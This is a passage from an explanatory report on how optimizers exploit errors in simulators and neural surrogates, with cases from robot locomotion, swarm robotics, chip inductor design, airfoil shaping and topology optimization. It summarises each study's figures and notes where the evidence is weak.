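Singh found that the disagreement ranks errors well but greatly underestimates their size. After 100 predicted steps, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. If the disagreement were the right size and the errors were normally distributed, the true value would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction 68 percent of the time. After 100 steps, it did so 4.6 percent of the time.

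To reach 68 percent, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement between the heads by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. Because this factor grows with the length of the prediction, no single penalty weight can correct for it, as a larger one could if the factor were constant. The disagreement is small partly because the heads share 89 percent of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

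These figures come from the developers' recording, which may have been part of the released model's training data. They describe ordinary trotting, so they may be too favourable for the states that a failing policy reaches. Adding the penalty did not fix the rebuilt simulators either. When Singh gave one of them five heads, one policy trained in it stood still and another fell in every episode.

### Better predictions and worse policies

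The released model gave better policies than the rebuilt ones, so Singh next made 18 copies of it and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo test bed. One would expect this to help, since the policies would be tested in the same physics.

On new recordings of the developers' policy walking in the test bed, all 18 copies predicted the motion better than the released model over short horizons of one and eight steps. Singh scored each policy on how closely it followed its speed commands, with no credit after a fall. On this scale, the developers' policy scores 0.94, standing still scores 0.07, and the two policies from the released model scored 0.61 and 0.57. Despite their better predictions, 13 of the 18 copies failed, meaning that most of the policies from each scored below 0.15.

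| Size of each training adjustment | Extra training steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 |

This may be partly because eight steps is too short a test. Policies train on 100 predicted steps, and only two of the 18 copies were more accurate than the released model over that length. But the error at 100 steps did not clearly predict which copies would work either (its rank correlation with success was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.65).

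The recordings used for these tests come from a policy that already walks well, whereas a policy in training tries many other movements. If an engineer had chosen the three copies with the lowest one-step error, all three would have failed. Running the developers' policy inside each copy ranked the copies best, although Singh warns that this may only measure how much each copy differs from the original.

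The failure rate of 13 out of 18 can't be generalized to all learned simulators, because Singh chose the amounts of extra training to find where policies stop walking, and the tests cluster around that point. All the copies also descend from one model. The result still shows that a simulator can become more accurate on a standard test while the policies trained in it get worse.

### The "optimization illusion" in chip design

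Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call a surrogate's false success the "optimization illusion". They design inductors, tiny metal coils that take up much of the area of a high-frequency radio chip. A search that runs an electromagnetic solver for every candidate coil can take more than a day, so they evaluate candidates with a neural-network surrogate instead.

Let J be the amount by which a design misses its targets, and x̂ the design that the optimizer chooses. The illusion is that

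J(surrogate's prediction for x̂) ≈ 0, while J(solver's result for x̂) ≫ 0

even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out data. According to Song and colleagues, this happens when the search leaves the range of the training data, especially near the limits of what a coil can achieve. Their account of the data helps to explain why. Engineers usually spread their training examples evenly over the possible shapes, but the relation between shape and performance is so uneven that most examples end up with common kinds of performance. Few lie near the limits, which is where a search for the best coil goes.

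A small error in the predicted curve can make a design miss its target. An inductor's quality factor, a measure of how little energy it loses, rises to a peak at some frequency and then falls. In an illustration from Song and colleagues, the surrogate's curve has nearly the right shape, but its peak is at the wrong frequency. An engineer who needs a high quality factor at 50 gigahertz could reject a coil whose predicted curve looked good on a plot.

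Song and colleagues do not report both predicted and verified scores for any design affected by the illusion, so the paper doesn't show how large the error gets. The closest figures are for three networks that turn a desired response into a coil layout. When the team ran the layouts through the solver, the typical error was 12.9 percent for an ordinary network, 4.1 percent for one that predicts a range of possible layouts, and 2.7 percent for an improved version of the second. These figures measure general accuracy, not error at an optimum. For comparison, the team's main example required the inductance to be within 5 percent of its target.

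In that example, the full method produced a coil with an inductance of 0.29 nanohenries against a target of 0.30, and a quality factor of 27.5. A rival method reached a quality factor of 27.7 but took 49 minutes instead of two. The paper states that the new method eliminates the illusion because predictions and solver results agree in its examples, but it doesn't test the same search without the safeguards. The paper is therefore good evidence that chip designers recognise the problem, but weak evidence of how large it is.

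### Errors measured in other designs

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers on 103 design tasks, most of which use a fast surrogate. For wing sections, the surrogate is a neural network called NeuralFoil. Compared with XFOIL, a standard airflow program, NeuralFoil's average error in drag can be as low as 0.37 percent when the air follows the surface smoothly, and is about 2 percent after a stall.

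Even with the same surrogate, the error at the optimum depends heavily on the score being optimized. When the task was to minimize drag over several flight conditions, the surrogate was off by at most 2.67 percent on the optimizers' best designs. When the task was to maximize the ratio of lift to drag in one condition, the error was about 9 percent on the best design and reached about 18 percent on some designs along the way. Fazliani and colleagues give two reasons for the larger errors. The best designs lay at the edge of the range where NeuralFoil is reliable, and a ratio can magnify errors. If predicted lift is 4 percent too high and predicted drag 4 percent too low, the ratio is about 8 percent too high.

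Errors were larger for whole cars. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) describes cars that several methods reshaped until a surrogate predicted 30 percent less drag. In a full airflow simulation of 20 cars per method, the average reduction was between 17 and 21 percent. The surrogate predicts only the drag from air pressure, while the full simulation also includes friction along the surface, so some of this shortfall was not caused by the search. The cars still had much less drag than the originals, although some methods produced unrealistic shapes.

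Sometimes the reference program fails on the design the optimizer chooses. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) removed a constraint that kept the search where the surrogate was confident. The predicted objective improved by 17 percent, but the upper surface of the new wing section crossed the lower one. XFOIL, the reference program, failed to produce an answer at 92 percent of the operating points near the flight path. The surrogate's median error at the remaining points was 13 percent, which understates the problem because it excludes the points where XFOIL failed.

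In *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure* (2026), an unrestricted search moved into regions with little training data, where the surrogate's predictions were systematically too high. The resulting sensor layout was effectively useless in a full simulation of the gas. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power electronics, also found that optimizers exploited surrogate error at the edges of the design space.

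Other surrogates led optimizers to good designs. *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026) compares lenses optimized with a surrogate to lenses optimized with the full solver. When tested in the full solver, both sets performed comparably, and the surrogate's lens was slightly better for the larger design. The score computed with the full solver probably has many small peaks where a search can get stuck, and the surrogate seems to have made them easier to avoid.

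In *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (2026), a policy edited battery cooling channels to improve the performance predicted by a surrogate model. The surrogate and a full fluid simulation agreed in 116 of 120 comparisons on whether the policy's edit or a random edit was better. Picking the better edit is easier than predicting the size of the improvement. The comparisons reused 30 designs under four conditions, so they are not 120 independent trials.

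The same surrogate can work for one target and not for another. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) describes a search for structures that let a band of frequencies through or block it. Searching with the surrogate alone worked about as well as using the full solver for every candidate when the goal was to let a band through, but much worse when the goal was to block one. The suggested reason is that structures that let a band through are more common in the design space, so the search could find good ones within the range of the training data.

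### How common are large errors at the optimum?

These cases show that a simulator can be accurate on ordinary candidates and badly wrong about the one the optimizer chooses, whether it uses physical equations or a learned model. This can happen even in a small search space, as with the quadruped, which had only two parameters. It can also happen when the simulator is accurate on held-out data, as it did with the ANYmal policies.

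We don't know how often this happens, because nobody chose these cases at random. Researchers often report a failed search to explain why they added a safeguard, and a successful one to show that their surrogate is good. Fazliani and colleagues come closest to a survey, but they discuss error figures for only two wing-section tasks. In their car task, every optimizer produced a car with very low predicted drag and an unrealistically drooping rear. They suspect that the optimizers exploited the surrogate, but they had no full simulation to measure the error against.

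Most of the measured errors are also differences between the outputs of two programs. If a surrogate learns from an airflow solver and engineers check the winning design in the same solver, they can't detect errors caused by physics that the solver leaves out. The error relative to a real wing could be larger or smaller. Among the cases with numbers, only the quadruped's errors were measured on hardware.

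A large overestimate doesn't always mean a bad choice. The cars lost at least about a third of their predicted improvement, but the rest was still worth having. The quadruped's winning gaits, by contrast, covered 411 millimetres on average when gaits covering more than 900 were available. To estimate how often optimizers miss much better candidates, researchers would need the real scores of the winners and a sample of the rejected candidates, across many projects chosen without regard to their results.

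## Does searching harder in simulation make the real result worse?

Testing only an optimizer's final choice shows how wrong the simulator is about that choice, but not whether a shorter search would have found a better one. To learn that, researchers have to save candidates at several stages of a search and test each in reality. Roboticists in Brussels did this with a swarm of small robots and found that the last part of the search made the real swarm perform worse.

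### Overdesign in a robot swarm

Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, used 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across. The robots started at random positions in a walled arena of about 5 square metres and had four minutes to gather on either of two black circles. The score was the share of robots on the more popular circle at the end:

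F = max(Nₐ, N_b) / N

If 12 robots end up on one circle, 5 on the other and 3 elsewhere, the swarm scores 0.6.

Every robot ran the same neural network, which turned 24 sensor readings into speeds for the two wheels. An evolutionary algorithm called EvoStick tuned the network's 50 adjustable parameters. In each iteration it ran 100 networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20, and filled the other 80 places with mutated copies of them. A full search of 256 iterations took 256,000 simulated runs. The team repeated the search 30 times and saved the best network after iterations 4, 16, 64 and 256. It then ran each of these 120 networks once more in simulation and once on the real robots. A tracking system scored the real runs automatically and steered the robots to their starting positions, so the experimenters had little influence on the results.

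Between iterations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the real robots. Both changes were statistically significant. Birattari and colleagues use the term "overdesign" for this effect, in which optimizing past some point improves the swarm's performance in simulation but worsens it on the real robots.

The paper gives the average scores only in a graph, and four snapshots are too few to locate the turning point. The team tried only one task and one design method and calls the results preliminary. Still, the evidence is unusually direct, because it comes from 30 separate searches and 120 trials with 20 robots each, and the networks in each comparison differed only in the amount of search.

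If the simulator leaves out a harmful effect, the real value should rise and then fall as the search continues. In the invented response x − x²/20, for example, the real value peaks halfway through the search.

### The analogy with overfitting

Birattari and colleagues designed the experiment to test an analogy with overfitting in machine learning. A neural network trained on a fixed set of examples first learns patterns that also hold for new examples. If training goes on too long, the network begins to fit peculiarities of the training set, and its error on new examples rises while its error on the training set keeps falling. The simulator corresponds to the training examples and reality to the new ones.

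The analogy also applies to the controller's complexity. Statisticians divide prediction error into bias, which comes from a model too simple to fit the pattern, and variance, which comes from the model's sensitivity to its particular training examples. Adding parameters reduces bias and increases variance, so the total error falls and then rises. By the same reasoning, a very flexible controller should perform better than a simpler one in simulation but worse in reality.

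Birattari had seen a similar effect in 2009 without a physical simulator. As he tuned a search algorithm on one instance of a mathematical problem, its results on that instance kept improving, but its results on a second instance eventually got worse.

However, the usual cure for overfitting, adding more training examples, doesn't work here. In machine learning it normally helps because the added examples come from the same source as the new ones the system will face. A swarm simulator can supply any number of runs with new starting positions, but they all share the same errors. A whole simulator is therefore more like a single training example, and EvoStick used only one simulator. The team measured the rise in the simulated score in fresh runs, so it came from networks getting better at the simulated task, not from lucky starting positions.

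### A second simulator in place of reality

A controller can evidently lose performance just because the conditions differ from those in which an optimizer tuned it. Roboticists often attribute the reality gap to the real world being more complex than a simulator. Ligot and Birattari tested this explanation in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* by replacing the real world with a second simulator, which they call a pseudo-reality. They designed controllers on one simulator and evaluated them on the other, then swapped the two. Performance fell even when the simulator used for evaluation could not have been the more complex one.

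In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022), the two simulators, A and B, differ only in the noise they add to the sensors and motors. B has three times as much noise in the wheels as A and 18 times as much in the light sensors, and its robots fail to locate a neighbour 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent in A. Ligot and Birattari picked B by trial and error to reproduce an earlier result, in which neural networks beat a rival design method in simulation but lost to it on real robots. The first experiment therefore shows only that such a pair of simulators exists. In a second experiment, they drew the noise settings at random from a range around A's and again found drops in performance.

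The 2022 paper also checks both simulators against real robots, using 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all designed using simulator A. Predictions from A were typically off by 100 percent of the real score, and predictions from B by about 51 percent. B was only slightly better at picking the winner from a pair of controllers. It was correct 54 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for A.

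Ligot and Birattari tested whether controllers designed on B, which gave the better predictions, also work better in reality. They used two tasks, foraging and gathering, and two design methods, EvoStick and Chocolate, which assembles controllers from ready-made modules. They designed 80 controllers and ran each once on 20 real robots. The table gives the average share of the simulated score that the controllers lost in reality.

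| Design method | Designed on A | Designed on B |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick (neural network) | 81% | 86% |
| Chocolate (modules) | 29% | 25% |

Changing the simulator made no clear difference. B had evaluated the old controllers more accurately than A partly because no optimizer had searched it. When EvoStick searched B, B's scores were as inflated as A's. Held-out data in machine learning also give inflated scores if someone trains on them.

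The experiment had ten controllers for each combination of method, simulator and task, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. A and B also share their physics, so the experiment doesn't test whether better physics would have helped. But it shows that a simulator's accuracy on one optimizer's solutions is a poor guide to its accuracy on the solutions an optimizer would find by searching in that simulator.

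### Neural networks and ready-made modules

EvoStick lost more than 80 percent of its simulated score and Chocolate less than 30, although both used the same simulators and robots. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on a larger scale. On five tasks, it tested nine ways of evolving neural networks, several with much more sophisticated search algorithms than EvoStick's. Each method produced ten controllers per task, with 200,000 simulated runs for each controller.

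Chocolate has far fewer choices. It builds controllers from six behaviours, such as stopping or moving towards a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black floor. A controller can contain at most four behaviours, with at most four ways of leaving each. An optimizer selects the behaviours and conditions and tunes their settings within these limits.

In simulation, the neural networks generally did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better. On the real robots, they all did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than robots that wandered at random. The differences between the neural methods also disappeared, so the more sophisticated searches gave no advantage.

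The random walk, included as a control, scored about the same in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator is reasonably accurate, and that the other controllers lost performance because an optimizer had tuned them to it. That is plausible, but a random walk is also an easy case for a simulator. The real robots stuck to walls and to each other, where simulated robots slid past, and this mattered in the clusters that the evolved swarms tended to form. A robot that turns away from every obstacle would have this problem less often, even if an optimizer had designed it.

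Chocolate's success also has two possible explanations. Hasselmann and colleagues credit the small number of possible controllers, which leaves an optimizer less room to fit the simulator's peculiarities. But people wrote the modules, and a sensible routine for following a light may work on real robots because of what its programmer knew. Separating these explanations would require an equally small set of controllers that no expert had designed. Either way, all the methods had the same number of simulated runs, so that number could not have predicted which of them would fail.

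### More parameters in a wing section

Extra degrees of freedom can make a design worse in practice even if the simulator is right about every condition it computes. Drela's experiments with wing sections, in which the optimizer added the bumps described earlier, show how this happens.

The wing section of a human-powered aircraft has to work over a range of lift coefficients, a measure of lift that allows for speed and wing area. The range here was about 1.0 to 1.5. Drela first minimized drag at a single value, 1.25, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free parameters. Each increase lowered the drag there by less, and with 40 the range over which the new section beat the old one had shrunk almost to nothing. (Drela puts the final reduction in drag at 13 percent, but the two drag values printed in the paper imply 16.)

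The bump explains the narrow range. Air flowing over this kind of wing separates from the surface, leaves a pocket of slow air, and then reattaches, which causes drag. The optimizer raised the surface just enough to fill the pocket. But the pocket moves when the lift changes. At lower lift the air separated from the bump itself and left a larger pocket than before. At higher lift the flow became turbulent well ahead of the bump, which increased friction and soon led to a stall.

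When Drela optimized the airfoil at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5, it developed a bump for each condition, and drag was still high between those two coefficients. With six conditions and 90 parameters, it developed six bumps, but the drag peaks between conditions were much smaller, and the airfoil was slightly better than the original over the lower part of the lift range.

A second example, a wing section near the speed of sound, followed the same pattern. Optimizing it at Mach 0.74 cut drag at that speed by 37 percent but raised it considerably at lower speeds. A version scored at four speeds seemed to be an improvement across the range.

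Drela concludes that the number of conditions in the score has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. He described the shape as a sum of waves along the surface, in which the kth wave has k humps and hollows, so doubling the number of waves halves the width of the narrowest bump that the optimizer can make. Narrower bumps suit a narrower range of conditions, so the conditions in the score must be closer together. Each condition requires its own airflow calculation, so a design with twice the parameters takes about twice as much computation to evaluate.

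Drela found the high drag by running the same airflow program at conditions between the chosen ones, so the result doesn't show that the program was wrong. The paper reports no wind-tunnel test of the bumpy sections, so the program may or may not have been accurate for them. The score left out the conditions in between, which more simulation could cover. In the swarm experiments, by contrast, the simulator differed from the real robots, and no number of extra simulator runs would have revealed the difference.

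### Longer searches in learned simulators

No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the overdesign experiment in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work on swarms, *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), tested controllers on real robots but did not vary the amount of search. Its results were mixed. On one task the real swarm did better than the simulated one because a safety feature missing from the simulator slowed the robots down, and the task rewarded slower movement.

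Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), however, varied the amount of search inside a learned simulator in *CriticJEPA*. The simulator predicts where a simulated four-legged robot in a maze will end up after a series of actions, and a planner adjusts the actions step by step to bring the predicted end point closer to a goal. They stopped the planner after different numbers of steps and ran the actions in the physics program that the learned simulator imitates. The predicted distance from the goal kept falling, but the true distance, measured in the learned simulator's internal units, fell from 25.3 with no adjustment to 23.0 after 10 steps and 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90.

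The rise at the end is small, so this is closer to a plateau than to overdesign. But the model had also lost its ability to tell good plans from bad ones. It picked the best of eight plans from long searches 12.0 percent of the time, when guessing would give 12.5, compared with 27 percent for eight recorded series of actions. The long searches may have produced plans of similar quality, which would make them harder to rank. However, that can't explain why the model's predictions were too optimistic. On average, it underestimated the distance by 17.4 for the optimized plans and by only 1.9 for the recorded ones.

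The search still helped. The optimized plan selected using the model ended an average distance of 24.3 from the goal, compared with 30.1 for the recorded plan selected the same way. An optimizer can therefore find better candidates than ordinary data contain, while making the simulator useless for choosing among them.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) describes the same combination in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. With a single plan per attempt, a larger search raised the success rate from 12.5 to 67.4 percent. But after that search, the plan with the best predicted score did about as well as a plan drawn at random from the final candidates.

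The useful amount of search varies widely. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) finds that one model succeeds 96 percent of the time on a similar pushing task with either 8 or 30 rounds of search. For other combinations of model and task, the smallest sufficient search ranged from 3.3 to 80 percent of the full search.

Chen's *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) is weak evidence that searching harder does harm. Chen varied the number of updates used to plan one decision in the block-pushing task. Out of 16 attempts at each setting, 9 succeeded with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12 updates. The two additional failures at 12 updates came from the same scene, which Chen ran with two versions of the model. In each case, the plan that failed had a better predicted score than the one that succeeded.

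These planners choose actions for a few moments and then observe the world again, which limits the effect of any error. Training a policy inside a learned simulator is riskier because the policy can adapt to the same error over many updates. *PlayWorld* (2026), which trains robot arms in a learned video simulator, reports that several comparison runs partly collapsed into actions that scored well in the model but made no sense in reality. Such training can raise the score in the model while the real success rate falls, the same pattern Birattari and colleagues found.

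### When simulated and real scores rise together

Simulated and real performance can also improve together. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained robot arms by reinforcement learning in simulation and tested saved versions of the policy on a real robot along the way. Real success generally rose with simulated success. On a peg-insertion task, the method succeeded in 42.5 percent of real attempts, compared with 32.5 percent for a method that only imitated real and simulated examples.

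This policy may have avoided the swarm's decline because it kept learning from real demonstrations while training in simulation, which was meant to limit how far it drifted. EvoStick had no such constraint. This policy's training may also have stopped before any decline would have begun. Birattari and colleagues would have missed the later fall if they had ended their searches at iteration 64. A positive correlation across saved versions is therefore reassuring only for the amount of search it covers.

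In other cases of close agreement, nobody had optimized the policy in the simulator. *X2Real* (2026) tested a robot policy, trained without simulated data, on matching simulated and real tasks. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 across general handling tasks, but it fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. On one task, placing glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded 70 percent of the time in reality and never in simulation. No optimizer had favoured overestimates, so the simulator's errors could make the policy look worse as easily as better.

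A simulator used to evaluate policies can show when training has gone on too long. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared simulated and real success rates at several stages of training. For one policy that packed soft toys, both rates peaked at iteration 5,000 and had dropped considerably by iteration 7,000. In the swarm, EvoStick was maximizing the simulated score, so that score kept rising and did not show when training had gone on too long.

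*World-Gymnast* (2026) comes close to directly testing how using a simulator to evaluate policies differs from using it to optimize them. Its baseline was a policy trained in SIMPLER, a simulator that other researchers had built for evaluating robot policies. The policy transferred poorly, even though it was trained on digital copies of the tasks the real robot would face. Weak training may be part of the reason, since the policy completed the tasks in SIMPLER so rarely at first that the team had to reward partial progress.

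Simulated and real results can disagree even without an optimizer. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared the rankings of nine robot models in simulated and real tests and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58. The gaps were smaller on tasks with simple contact and room for error, where a longer search should also be least likely to make real results worse.

Some roboticists have the opposite worry, that training doesn't search hard enough. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) argues that current practice focuses on making simulators realistic and assumes that training will find nearly the best behaviour in them. Often it may not, because a detailed simulator can be hard to learn in. A team whose policy still scores far below the best possible in simulation has good reason to search harder, as long as it keeps testing on the real robot.

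## What happens when the simulator is made more accurate?

When engineers find an optimizer exploiting an error in a simulator, they naturally want to correct the error. This sometimes solves the problem, but the optimizer may then exploit another error that improves its score almost as much. An example from structural engineering is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Checkerboards in structural design

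In topology optimization, an engineer specifies the loads on a part and the amount of material it may use. A program divides the available space into small squares and calculates how much material to put in each, usually to make the part as stiff as possible. Early programs often filled whole regions with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares. The solid squares meet only at their corners, which have no width to carry a load, so the true stiffness of a fine checkerboard is zero.

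By the mid-1990s, engineers had traced the checkerboard pattern to the way simulators calculate deformation. The simplest square element has a node at each of its four corners. The program calculates how far the nodes move and interpolates the movement in between. In a checkerboard, every node touches two diagonally opposite solid squares. When the part stretches evenly, these squares pull on the node with equal and opposite forces, so the node moves as it would in a solid block. Each solid square therefore deforms and resists as if it were part of a solid block. Half the squares are solid, so the simulator gives the checkerboard a stiffness of 0.5, compared with 1 for solid material.

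No real arrangement of the same weight does as well in every direction. The table compares ways of using half the material when a part stretches along one axis with its sides held in place. (The figures assume a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, which is typical of metals.)

| Half-solid material | Stiffness (solid = 1) |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, four-node elements | 0.5 |
| Thin solid and empty layers, stretched along the layers | 0.46 |
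| Checkerboard, nine-node elements | 0.172 |
| Uniform half-density material with a strong penalty | 0.125 |
| Checkerboard in reality | 0 |

Smaller squares usually make this kind of calculation more accurate, but here they don't help. The argument for 0.5 doesn't depend on the size of the squares, so the optimizer produces a finer checkerboard with the same false stiffness.

Nine-node elements do help. They have extra nodes at the centre of the square and the middle of each side. Because the squares across each side are empty, nothing holds these nodes in place, and the solid square can bend and relax between its corners. Each solid square then resists about a third as much as before, and the checkerboard's stiffness drops to 0.172. This value is still wrong, but it is low enough to remove the exploit in the standard form of the problem, where the optimizer can also choose fine composites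 such as the layered one.

Factories can't make most fine composites, so engineers usually want every square to be either solid or empty. They can encourage this by setting a square's stiffness to ρᵖ, where ρ is its density and p is a penalty exponent. With p = 3, a half-density square uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness. This penalty makes a uniform region less stiff than a nine-node checkerboard of the same weight, which has a stiffness of 0.172, so the checkerboard can return even though the simulator is as accurate as before. For this load, the two are equally stiff at p ≈ 2.5.

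Most later remedies restrict the design instead of changing the elements. A filter averages each square with its neighbours, which blurs a checkerboard into the uniform material that the penalty discourages. Engineers can also limit the total length of the boundary between solid and empty material. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a full checkerboard has 19,800 edges between solid and empty squares, while a part that fills one half of the grid has 100. Limiting how sharply density changes from one square to the next also works. These restrictions also prevent the design from developing ever thinner struts as the squares get smaller. Filters add little computation, whereas nine-node elements give the simulator about four times as many nodes to calculate.

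### Wing sections from two airflow programs

Nine-node elements are clearly more accurate than four-node ones. Airflow programs are harder to rank, because a slower program can add some physics but leave out other physics that a faster one includes. In *To CFD or Not to CFD?* (2022), Adler, Gray and Martins ran more than 500 optimizations of wing sections to see how the choice of program affects the optimized shape.

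XFOIL, a panel code, needed less computation. It calculates friction only in a thin layer of air along the wing's surface. It predicts where this layer changes from smooth to turbulent, which matters because turbulent flow causes more friction. But it can't represent shock waves, which form on a wing near the speed of sound and greatly increase drag. ADflow, which needed more computation, solves averaged equations for turbulent flow all around the wing. It can represent shocks, but it treats the surface layer as turbulent everywhere.

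Each optimizer had to minimize drag at a fixed lift without making the section too small or its front edge too sharp. When Adler and colleagues varied the speed, optimizing with XFOIL produced similar shapes at every speed, because its equations don't penalize shapes that cause shocks. They then tested the resulting designs in ADflow. Above Mach 0.65, the XFOIL designs had increasingly more drag than the ADflow designs. At Mach 0.8, the XFOIL design had more than four times the drag of the ADflow design, which had no shocks.

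At lower speeds, XFOIL may give a better design than ADflow, even though it needs less computation. At Mach 0.3, the researchers varied the Reynolds number, which increases with a wing's size and speed, from values typical of model aircraft to values typical of ship propellers. XFOIL always predicted less drag for its own designs than for ADflow's, by about 30 percent at Reynolds numbers of 5 to 10 million. The XFOIL designs kept the airflow smooth over more of the surface, which brings no benefit in ADflow.

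To check the cause, Adler and colleagues also ran XFOIL with turbulence switched on from the front edge. For most Reynolds numbers, the resulting shapes and their drag were close to ADflow's, so the difference came mostly from this assumption about turbulence and not from ADflow's more detailed treatment of everything else.

The size of the saving is less certain, because the designs were both selected and evaluated with XFOIL. Picking the designs that look best in XFOIL would by itself overstate how good they are, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Above a Reynolds number of 10 million, the sections optimized with XFOIL became so thick that the minimum area no longer constrained most of them. Adler and colleagues expect the real flow to separate from such thick shapes and increase drag, which XFOIL would not capture. This looks like an exploit, but the study doesn't confirm it, because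 they evaluated all the designs in this part with XFOIL and report no wind-tunnel tests.

XFOIL also has a small numerical error. It divides the surface into flat panels, and its predicted drag rises and falls slightly each time the start of turbulence moves from one panel to the next. These ripples are under 2 percent of the drag, too small to matter much when analysing a single wing, but an optimizer that follows the slope can get stuck in one. Two searches that began with the same shape, one tilted at 4 degrees to the air and the other at 5, ended at different designs. Doubling the number of panels made the ripples narrower but did not remove them.

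### Swimming with a full fluid simulation

The best evidence for higher fidelity in robot training comes from *Learning Agile Swimming* (Lin, Liu and Wang, 2024), which also trained a robotic fish. The ETH Zurich fish needed a limit on its stroke frequency because its simple fluid model rewarded an untested flutter. Lin, Liu and Wang instead simulated the water around their fish in three dimensions and let the policy command its three joints directly, with no trajectory generator.

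The simulator takes two seconds to compute each second of swimming on a personal computer with a good graphics card. Training took 11 hours and covered about five and a half hours of simulated swimming, in a million steps of a fiftieth of a second each. The policy then worked on the real fish without further training. With a target 1.5 metres behind it, the fish bent sharply to turn round in about a second, beat its tail rapidly to gain speed, and then coasted to the target. Its movements closely matched those in the simulation. On a star-shaped course with 21 waypoints, the fish was faster with this policy than with three existing controllers and used similar energy, although each controller had only three runs.

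So an unconstrained policy can use fast strokes that also work in real water, if it trains in a simulator that calculates what the water does. But the comparison with the ETH fish is loose. The two robots have different bodies and motors, and Lin and colleagues gave fast joint movement a small penalty, which would discourage a flutter in any simulator. They checked the simulator with steady movements at 0.5 and 1 hertz but don't report how fast the policy's strokes were, so the policy may have succeeded outside the tested range.

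Lin and colleagues used three techniques to match their simulated fish to the real one, and tested what happened when they left out each in turn. The real fish performed worse every time, and worst without the motor calibration, so a detailed fluid simulation did not make up for a wrong motor model. Even with all three techniques, the real fish did worse than the simulated one, which the team attributes to differences in the skin's shape and materials.

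Maloney and colleagues at ETH used an idealized motor model in training, and their fish still swam. They measured the motor only afterward. The measured model predicted the motor's angle to within about 1.0 degree, compared with 3.6 degrees for the idealized one. They suggest that the fish could swim despite this error because its strokes were limited, but write that their experiments can't settle whether a better fluid model would have worked in place of the limit.

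### Better models of a robot's motors

Engineers who want a more accurate simulator of a legged robot usually work on the motors. They record how a motor responds to commands, then add to the simulator a physical formula or a small neural network fitted to the recordings. In the running experiments by Tao and colleagues, a detailed motor model removed the false reward for torque that the hardware can't produce.

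Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, point out two limits to this approach. Most of the successes involve motors with low gear ratios, where torque closely follows the electric current. At high gear ratios, friction and slack in the gears dominate, and a few fitted parameters can't capture them. Engineers also have to repeat the measurements whenever they replace a motor or move to another robot.

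An alternative is to leave the simulator alone and change the robot. A fast controller in each joint corrects the motor so that it behaves like the simulator's ideal motor. In tests on a single joint with a 99:1 gearbox, the average deviation from the simulated angle fell from 2.8 degrees with the manufacturer's controller to 0.15 degrees. When a seven-joint arm reached for a target, the hand's deviation fell from 37 millimetres to 2.6. But a simple hand-tuned controller also reduced it to 4.7 millimetres, and matched the simulated hand speed more closely. These results come from five trials per method.

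This makes the simulator more accurate without changing its code. But Yamamori and colleagues note that it works only while the motor can physically follow the ideal response. If a policy has learned to command more torque than the motor can produce, no controller can supply it, so the exploit from the running experiments would remain.

### When a cruder simulator trains a better robot

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that adding physics to a simulator can make the policies trained in it worse. They trained policies to guide a four-legged robot through unfamiliar buildings using a depth camera. The "dynamic" simulator calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second, while the "kinematic" simulator had no leg physics and moved the robot to wherever its commanded speed would take it. They then tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby,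 with 15 runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Success in simulated lobby | Success in real lobby | Times too close to an obstacle, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, dynamic | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, dynamic | 20% | about 67% | 12.9 |
| Habitat, kinematic | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

Part of the reason is that a more accurate simulator is usually slower, so it provides less practice for the same computing budget. In one comparison, the kinematic simulator gave a policy ten times as much experience in less than half the time. This policy did better even when the researchers tested it in the dynamic simulator, where it had never trained.

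Truong and colleagues also blame overfitting to the simulator's physics. For one robot, policies trained in Habitat's dynamic version succeeded 49.8 percent of the time there but only 22.3 percent in iGibson's, even though the two simulators share a physics engine.

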